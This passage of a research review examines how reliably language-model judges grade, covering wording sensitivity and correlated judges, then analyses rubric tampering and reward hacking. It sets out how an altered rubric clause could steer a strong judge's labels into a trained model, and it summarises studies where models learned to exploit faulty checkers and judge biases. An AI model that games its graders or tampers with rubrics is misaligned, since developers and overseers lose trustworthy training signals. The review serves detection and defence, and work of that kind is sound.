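Two-option tasks also produce more agreement by chance. Two sets of random verdicts that are each 80% yes match on 68% of items on average, while two sets of random scores spread evenly over a ten-point scale match on 10%.

Subasic and colleagues call the result the "Binary Paradox". Raw overlap between verdicts was 0.32 on yes/no tasks and 0.14 on tasks with longer scales, so the yes/no tasks looked more stable. After correction for chance the order reversed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21 on the yes/no tasks and 0.28 on the others. (The overlap must count only items where all the verdicts matched. Five yes/no verdicts split three to two still agree on 40% of pairs, so average pairwise agreement could never be as low as 0.32.)

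These figures may include disagreements between models, but individual judges show the same pattern. Their average kappa across wordings was about 0.34 on the four yes/no tasks and 0.46 on the four tasks with longer scales.

The yes/no tasks in this study were all about dialogue, such as whether a reply is interesting, while several of the scored tasks had a reference answer or supporting evidence to check. In JudgeSense, the five-point task is the subjective one and the two-option tasks are easier to check. Both studies found less stability on the subjective tasks, even though these used the narrow scale in one study and the wide scale in the other. Subjectivity therefore probably has its own effect on stability, although neither study fully separates it from the effect of the scale.

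### The mix of items can decide the answer

The sentiment and toxicity ratings allow a better-controlled comparison because the same ten judges rated both kinds of sentence, using the same three levels of prompt detail and the same four scales.

| | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among human raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Judge designs with an average error above half a point | 3% | 83% |
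| Judges' agreement with people, basic prompt (alpha) | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Judges' agreement with people, detailed prompt (alpha) | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The prompt hardly mattered for sentiment but did matter for toxicity, so a study of only one would disagree with a study of only the other. The detailed prompt added definitions and examples, so this comparison doesn't test rewording alone. It still shows that the choice of items can determine the result even when the judges and designs stay the same.

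The same thing can happen when comparing strong and weak judges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rewording flips 2% of a strong judge's verdicts on clear items and 10% on ambiguous ones, while for a weak judge it flips 4% and 30%.

| Items in the test | Strong judge | Weak judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% clear, 10% ambiguous | 2.8% | 6.6% | 3.8 points |
| 10% clear, 90% ambiguous | 9.2% | 27.4% | 18.2 points |

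On 250 items, a gap of 3.8 points is only about ten verdicts, which researchers could easily dismiss as chance, while a gap of 18 points would be obvious.

However, ambiguous items don't always favour the stronger judge. In the paraphrasing study, gpt-oss-120B ranked first when judging whether an answer was correct but last when judging whether a reply was interesting, so the ranking of judges can depend on the items.

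Seemingly technical choices also change how many contested items a dataset contains. When Bellibatlu and colleagues built their preference task, they had to drop items whose human labels contradicted each other. They kept the most contested items first, which left 130 items, 75% of them unanimous. Keeping the clearest human majorities first would have left 106, 91% of them unanimous. They reasoned that a set on which people nearly always agree can't separate a competent judge from a mediocre one.

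### Judges from one company are not independent evidence

Models from one developer share training data, tuning methods and default settings. If those make one Qwen model sensitive to wording, they will probably affect other Qwen models too. Counting three Qwen models as three separate findings therefore overstates the evidence about judges in general.

Suppose every developer supplies $m$ judges whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. The standard error of the average across judges, which measures its uncertainty, is then larger than it would be for unrelated judges by a factor of

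$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges in their data by developer and estimated this factor at 1.4 to 1.6. The 24 judges therefore provided about as much information as 9 to 12 unrelated ones, which is 24 divided by the square of the factor.

The correction changes two of the four conclusions. The table gives p-values, adjusted for running four tests, for whether each average effect is larger than 0.02. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the true average were exactly 0.02.

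| Task | Developers | Average wording effect | p, judges counted separately | p, judges grouped by developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 6 | −0.181 | below 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Factuality | 8 | −0.057 | below 0.001 | 0.023 |
| Preference | 7 | −0.045 | 0.001 | 0.083 |
| Relevance | 8 | −0.034 | 0.013 | 0.11 |

Preference and relevance are no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Preference narrowly misses, with a p-value of 0.042 before the adjustment. The average effects are unchanged and only the uncertainty has grown, so neither result shows that the effect is negligible. With a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.02, only coherence would have passed, even with every judge counted separately.

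An earlier version of the benchmark compared three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. On any one task, the judges' effects differed by 0.014 to 0.122, while each judge's effects differed by 0.124 to 0.162 between tasks. With 25 judges, effects on one task differed by 0.122 to 0.270 between judges, and the median judge's effects differed by 0.146 between tasks. The researchers withdrew the claim because the original comparison had mostly measured how similar the three Claude models were.

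The other studies have the same problem when they compare strong and weak judges. Four of the seven judges in the scale-reversal study came from OpenAI, two from Alibaba and one from Google. The study's clearest generational improvement, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, is evidence only about OpenAI's models.

Comparing sizes within a family doesn't solve this, because each family is then one piece of evidence. Xu and colleagues had three families. If size made no difference, the larger model would still be steadier in all three one time in eight, so even that result would have been weak evidence for an effect of size. The larger model would have to be steadier in at least five out of five families for the probability of this happening by chance to fall below 5%. JudgeSense has usable size comparisons in four families, and they disagree.

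Differences between developers' models may also be larger than the effect of strength. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* reports that the choice of model was the largest source of variation on both its tasks, and that no model was always best. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* compares GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as essay graders, and its title gives a similar conclusion. A result for one company's judge may therefore not apply to another company's judge of similar strength.

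### JudgeSense withdrew its first findings on newer models

Different versions of JudgeSense support different conclusions about newer judges, so citations of it can conflict. An early version tested 13 judges on agreement between two wordings. These are its coherence results for pairs of judges from the same company.

| Older or smaller judge | Same score under both wordings | Newer or larger judge | Same score under both wordings |
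|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | GPT-5.5 | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91.7% | Qwen3.6 Flash | 51.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.1% |

The difference between the two Claude models was within sampling error. The 13-judge version concluded that neither parameter count nor release date predicts consistency. The September 2026 version attributes a stronger claim to its predecessor, that the newest models were the least consistent. It reports results that point the other way but makes no general claim about newer models.

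Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the early version after reviewers found serious flaws. Its 75 items were hard-coded, although the paper described them as coming from existing benchmarks. The correct answer always came first in the comparison tasks, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. In one factuality prompt, YES meant that the response contained errors, while in the others it meant that the response was right, so a judge that answered both kinds correctly appeared to contradict itself.

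The reversed prompt produced a flip rate of about 37% for all 13 judges. The researchers recognized the fault from this uniformity, since real differences between judges would be unlikely to produce such similar rates. The 13-judge version had already excluded the affected pairs from its reported scores.

The earlier version also swapped the order of about half the comparison pairs, but most judges still answered "A" every time. It attributed this to a strong preference for the first position. In the September version, which uses real items with human labels, judges typically chose "A" about half the time, so the earlier pattern probably came from the invented items or the test software.

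Newer models looked worse on coherence, which didn't involve the reversed prompt or the answer order, so neither can explain that result. The invented items and noise could both have contributed. The early version reported raw agreement without subtracting each judge's disagreement with itself, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording in Opus 4.7, which only runs at its default temperature, was probably random variation.

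The judges' agreement between wordings on coherence changed considerably once the researchers replaced the items and prompts. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99% to about 83%, Haiku 4.5 rose from 73% to 79%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 39% to 69%. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three shrank from 61 points to about 14. Wording still affected Qwen2.5 72B's coherence scores less than those of the newer Qwen models.

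The withdrawn version also contains a result that seems to show reasoning making a judge more sensitive to wording. When the researchers raised DeepSeek-R1's limit from 20 tokens to 1,024, giving it room to finish its reasoning, its agreement between wordings on coherence fell from 65% to 53%. This is very weak evidence because it comes from one judge on discredited items, without a rerun to measure noise.

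The rebuilt benchmark also had flaws before release. One draft assigned prompts to items in the same alternating pattern as the correct answers, so which prompt an item got revealed its answer. A judge that always gave the same answer would have appeared to strongly prefer certain wordings. The researchers found this flaw by checking how well a program with no understanding could score.

### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

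Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates that differed in wording and format. Exact-match scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because it is in an unexpected form. Some other methods use the option to which the model assigns the highest probability instead of the answer it writes.

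The paper scored the answers with such rules and again with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Under the rules, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with that standard deviation, so the correct figure is probably 1.7.) The templates also ranked the four open models much more consistently with the judge, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.30 under the rules.

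The problem comes more from poor rules than from using rules at all. On MATH, where a program recognized equivalent mathematical expressions, the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge also made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge.

In the paper's human check, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. A question's twelve answers were all correct or all wrong 73% of the time, but only 52% of the time on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. So even with people marking, rewording changed whether the model was right on about a quarter of questions, although overall accuracy hardly changed.

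Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that the two studies measure different things. Hua and colleagues varied the prompt that the tested model received and kept the judge's instructions essentially fixed. Their result shows that a judge can recognize the same correct answer in different forms, but not whether it would return the same verdict if its own instructions changed. As researchers rely more on judges to remove one source of sensitivity, the sensitivity that judges add matters more.

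That reply seems right, and it resolves most of the apparent conflict. The judges in *Flaw or Artifact?* were also given the correct answer, which probably helped keep their judgments consistent.

The objection still has some force for small judges. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that their strict answer formats keep lenient scoring from inflating their estimates, but unreadable replies still count as disagreements, and small models produce more of them. In the 13-judge version, Mistral 7B often answered "somewhat coherent" when the prompt asked for a number, which a person would understand but the program couldn't read.

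Unreadable replies that appear under every wording also lower agreement between repeated runs of the same wording, so subtracting that noise mostly removes their effect. Some of the effect remains if one wording triggers more unreadable replies than another, and raw flip rates always include it. A study that reports raw rates under a strict format can therefore make small judges look more sensitive to wording than they are and exaggerate the advantage of larger ones.

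## Would a stronger judge make rubric tampering more effective?

Suppose someone can edit a rubric but can't touch the judge or the model that trains on its labels. The argument that a stronger judge helps this person has three steps:

1. A tamperer wants labels to change in one direction, for instance towards approving a certain kind of answer.
2. A judge that responds to changes in a rubric's meaning will change the labels that way.
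3. If the judge is also steady on everything else, it will change few other labels, so the shift comes with little random error.

If this is right, the qualities that make a judge a good grader also make it useful to someone tampering with the rubric. The evidence for each step comes from different experiments, most of which did not study tampering.

### Flip rates don't show direction

Label changes are directed if most go the same way, and undirected if they roughly cancel out. A flip rate can't distinguish the two. If a rewording changes 8% of a safety judge's verdicts, the share of UNSAFE verdicts could have risen or fallen by up to eight points, or stayed the same. The wording effect in JudgeSense has the same limit, because it squares the change in probability and so loses the sign. Studies that report only these figures can't show that rewording alone helps a tamperer.

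In Weng and colleagues' study, nearly all the verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies moved towards SAFE, but that edit changed the policy's meaning. Verdicts also leaned towards SAFE when a policy described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour, with p-values of 0.003 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.039 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.049 for Gemini 3 Flash. Only the GPT-5.4-mini result would remain significant after a correction for testing four judges. The researchers also intended this rewrite to shift the policy's emphasis, so it is weak evidence about pure rewording.

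A wording-only edit that moved verdicts in one direction would be useful to a tamperer, because a reviewer reading the rubric would see nothing wrong with it. If the judge ignores such edits, as GPT-5.6 Sol mostly did, the tamperer has to change what the rubric asks for, which a careful reviewer could notice. So a stronger judge may well make tampering through wording harder and tampering with the rubric's requirements more effective.

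### Two judges and one altered clause

In a hypothetical example, two judges each compare 10,000 pairs of answers, and a tamperer has altered a rubric clause that applies to 1,000 of them. Judge A follows the altered clause 40% of the time and flips 10% of the other labels at random. Judge B follows it 90% of the time and flips 1% of the others.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Directed changes (of 1,000) | 400 | 900 |
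| Random changes (of 9,000) | 900 | 90 |
| All changed labels | 1,300 | 990 |
| Share of changes that serve the tamperer | 31% | 91% |

Judge A changes more labels in total, so a raw flip rate would make it look more affected by tampering, but Judge B makes more than twice as many changes that help the tamperer.

The difference is larger once a model trains on the labels. At the start of DPO training, each pair pushes the model equally hard. Suppose all 1,000 affected pairs originally pushed it the same way. With judge A, 600 still do and 400 push the opposite way, so the model learns the original rule at a fifth of its full strength. With judge B, only 100 still push the original way and 900 push the opposite way, so the model learns the opposite of the original rule.

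The same holds at the end of training. If the model treats a group of pairs alike and a share $p$ of them keep their original labels, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta M) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta M)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\beta M) = p$, or $\beta M = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Here $M$ measures how far the model has moved towards the answer that the original rubric preferred.

| | $\beta M$ with judge A | $\beta M$ with judge B |
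|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs under the altered clause | 0.41 | −2.20 |
| 9,000 other pairs | 2.20 | 4.60 |

Judge A's random flips weaken everything else the rubric teaches, which hurts the developer without helping the tamperer. The sign on the affected pairs changes once a judge follows the clause more than half the time, so going from 40% to 60% matters more to a tamperer than going from 60% to 90%. (The calculation assumes the model can't tell the flipped pairs from the rest. If judge A follows the clause only on the most blatant cases, the model could learn the altered rule for those.)

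Current judges may not differ this much. When Weng and colleagues replaced a whole policy, GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts than the much cheaper GPT-5.4-mini. For subtle clauses, current judges might differ as much as judges A and B do, but nobody has measured this.

### Random and systematic errors in training

Experiments with faulty reward signals support the distinction between directed and random changes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 such studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that how often a reward is wrong matters less than whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes mostly delay learning, but a model can learn to exploit predictable ones.

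The random flips in the example resemble an experiment from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered the trained model's score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. That is a modest loss, but other models in their survey did much worse with random flips.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested patterned errors by training small models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like answers with arbitrary results, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the error occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it because the extra reward was too small. That second result is the closest parallel to judge A, which follows the altered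 clause too rarely for a model to learn it.

These models were trained by reinforcement learning, where the checker scores new answers throughout. The model can therefore increasingly produce whatever the checker wrongly rewards, which can't happen when it trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs. A small directed error may do more damage in reinforcement learning than the DPO arithmetic suggests. Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

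A program checked the arithmetic, but there is similar evidence from language-model judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives a judge known biases and trains a model against it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the trained model exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. In another study they cover, reversing the meaning of the rubrics cut the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out did much less harm.

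### Accurate judges and flawed rubrics

The best evidence on how a judge's strength interacts with a bad rubric comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), although nobody had tampered with the rubrics in that study. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120B as the judge. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier judges 83% of the time, and gpt-oss-120B agreed 92% of the time.

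Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. For medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120B. The stronger judge made fewer errors for the model to exploit, as the third step of the argument requires.

But training with the stronger judge also made the model pick up the rubrics' flaws. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to errors it should avoid. After training with gpt-oss-120B, the model's medical answers were more complete, but the panel rated them 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness on a seven-point scale.

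The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, still produced the worse model. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 for gpt-oss-120B, probably because the weaker judge added its own mistakes to the rubric's. The rubric here was honest but incomplete. With a tampered rubric, which the experiment didn't test, the stronger judge could produce the worse model, because a weak judge that failed to apply the altered clause would protect the trained model from it.

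### Comparing labels before and after an edit

Judge B's steadiness also makes tampering easier to detect. The developer could keep the old labels, relabel the same pairs under the edited rubric and count the changes in each direction. If random flips go both ways equally often, judge A's changes would split 850 to 450 and judge B's 945 to 45.

Both of these splits are far too uneven to be chance under McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used to compare judges on the same items. But a developer who relabels a random sample of only 100 pairs would expect a split of about 9 to 4 with judge A, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 27% of the time. With judge B, the expected split is about 9 to 1, which chance would match or exceed 2% of the time.

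This only works if the sample includes pairs that the altered clause affects. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* reports that rubric edits which pass a benchmark check can shift a judge's verdicts outside that benchmark, and that the shift carries over into models trained on the labels. If a check left out the 1,000 affected pairs, it would find 1% of judge B's labels changed and 10% of judge A's, so the tampered rubric would look safer with judge B, which follows it more closely.

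Restoring the old rubric doesn't fix a model that has already trained on labels produced with the altered one. Chen and colleagues say the damage may be permanent, which seems too strong, since a developer who kept an earlier copy of the model could relabel the data and train again. But the developer would first have to notice the problem, and a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish tampering from an authorized edit, because a legitimate change to a criterion should also produce a directed shift.

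### Would a strong judge reject an odd criterion?

A capable judge might notice that a rubric clause is strange and refuse to apply it. The earlier evidence is mixed. Judges sometimes ignored a reference answer they knew to be false, but GPT-5.6 Sol followed a policy that permitted behaviour the strict policy treated as a violation. None of Weng and colleagues' policies contained a clause designed to look objectionable, so their results don't show when a judge would refuse.

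Mahmoud and colleagues provide new evidence against relying on judges to refuse to follow a rubric. With the rubric, the three frontier judges preferred the trained medical model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. If both figures cover the same prompts, the preference reversed on at least 64% of them. The judges evidently followed the rubric even when it conflicted with their own assessments of quality.

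Each criterion in those rubrics was probably reasonable on its own, so the judges had no obvious reason to object. The same would be true of a tampered clause that resembles ordinary policy language. The grading prompt also called only for an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, so judges had no obvious place to question the rubric itself. A developer could add a place for such objections, but none of these studies tested whether judges would use it well.

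### Would the judge's reasoning reveal the clause?

Written explanations help people find a judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases where the training judge credited a criterion that the panel rejected, then gave GPT-5.4 both sides' explanations and had it describe what went wrong. The most common mistake, at 33% of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

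This method finds errors in applying a rubric, so it would miss tampering when the judge applies the tampered clause correctly. The judge's explanation would cite the clause and reach the verdict it requires, and a panel reading the same rubric would agree. Someone comparing explanations from before and after the edit might see the clause appear in many new verdicts, which would be a useful clue, but there seems to be no published test of this.

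Reading the trained model's answers has more support. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the testbed with biased judges, an auditing agent that read those answers without knowing about the judge flagged all six runs where exploitation had occurred. The result is encouraging, but six runs is a very small sample, and this method detects the problem only after training has begun.

### Would a panel of judges help?

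Developers often combine several judges to reduce error. Suppose five judges label each pair independently and the majority decides. The rates from the example then give these results.

| | Follows the altered clause | Flips other labels |
|---|---|---|
| One judge like A | 40% | 10% |
| Five judges like A | 32% | 0.9% |
| One judge like B | 90% | 1% |
| Five judges like B | 99% | under 0.01% |

Voting removes nearly all the random flips in both cases, but it reduces the effect of tampering only when each judge ignores the altered clause more than half the time. With judges like B, voting makes the tampering slightly more effective, because all five read the same rubric and most of them follow the altered clause.

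Real judges' errors aren't independent, so a panel also removes less noise than this. The correction that cut the 24 judges in JudgeSense to the equivalent of 9 to 12 also applies to panels, using the correlation between the judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Yang and colleagues also found that mixing model families under one prompt did not make their errors independent.

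Panels should do better against accidental sensitivity to wording. In Weng and colleagues' study, judges mostly changed their verdicts on different logs. For every pair of judges, both changed their verdicts on fewer than 20% of the logs where either did. A majority vote would cancel many of those changes, but not the effect of moving from the strict to the lenient policy, which pushed all five judges towards SAFE.

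None of these studies tested a panel with a tampered rubric, so the case against panels is based on arithmetic and the strict-to-lenient results. It applies only to judges that share a rubric. If each judge had its own separately written rubric, a tamperer would have to alter several documents, and rubric tampering wouldn't affect a judge that had no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison shows that judges without a rubric can reveal a gap between what the rubric rewards and what looks like a good answer. But nobody had tampered with the rubric in that comparison, so a developer who uses such gaps to detect tampering can expect false positives.
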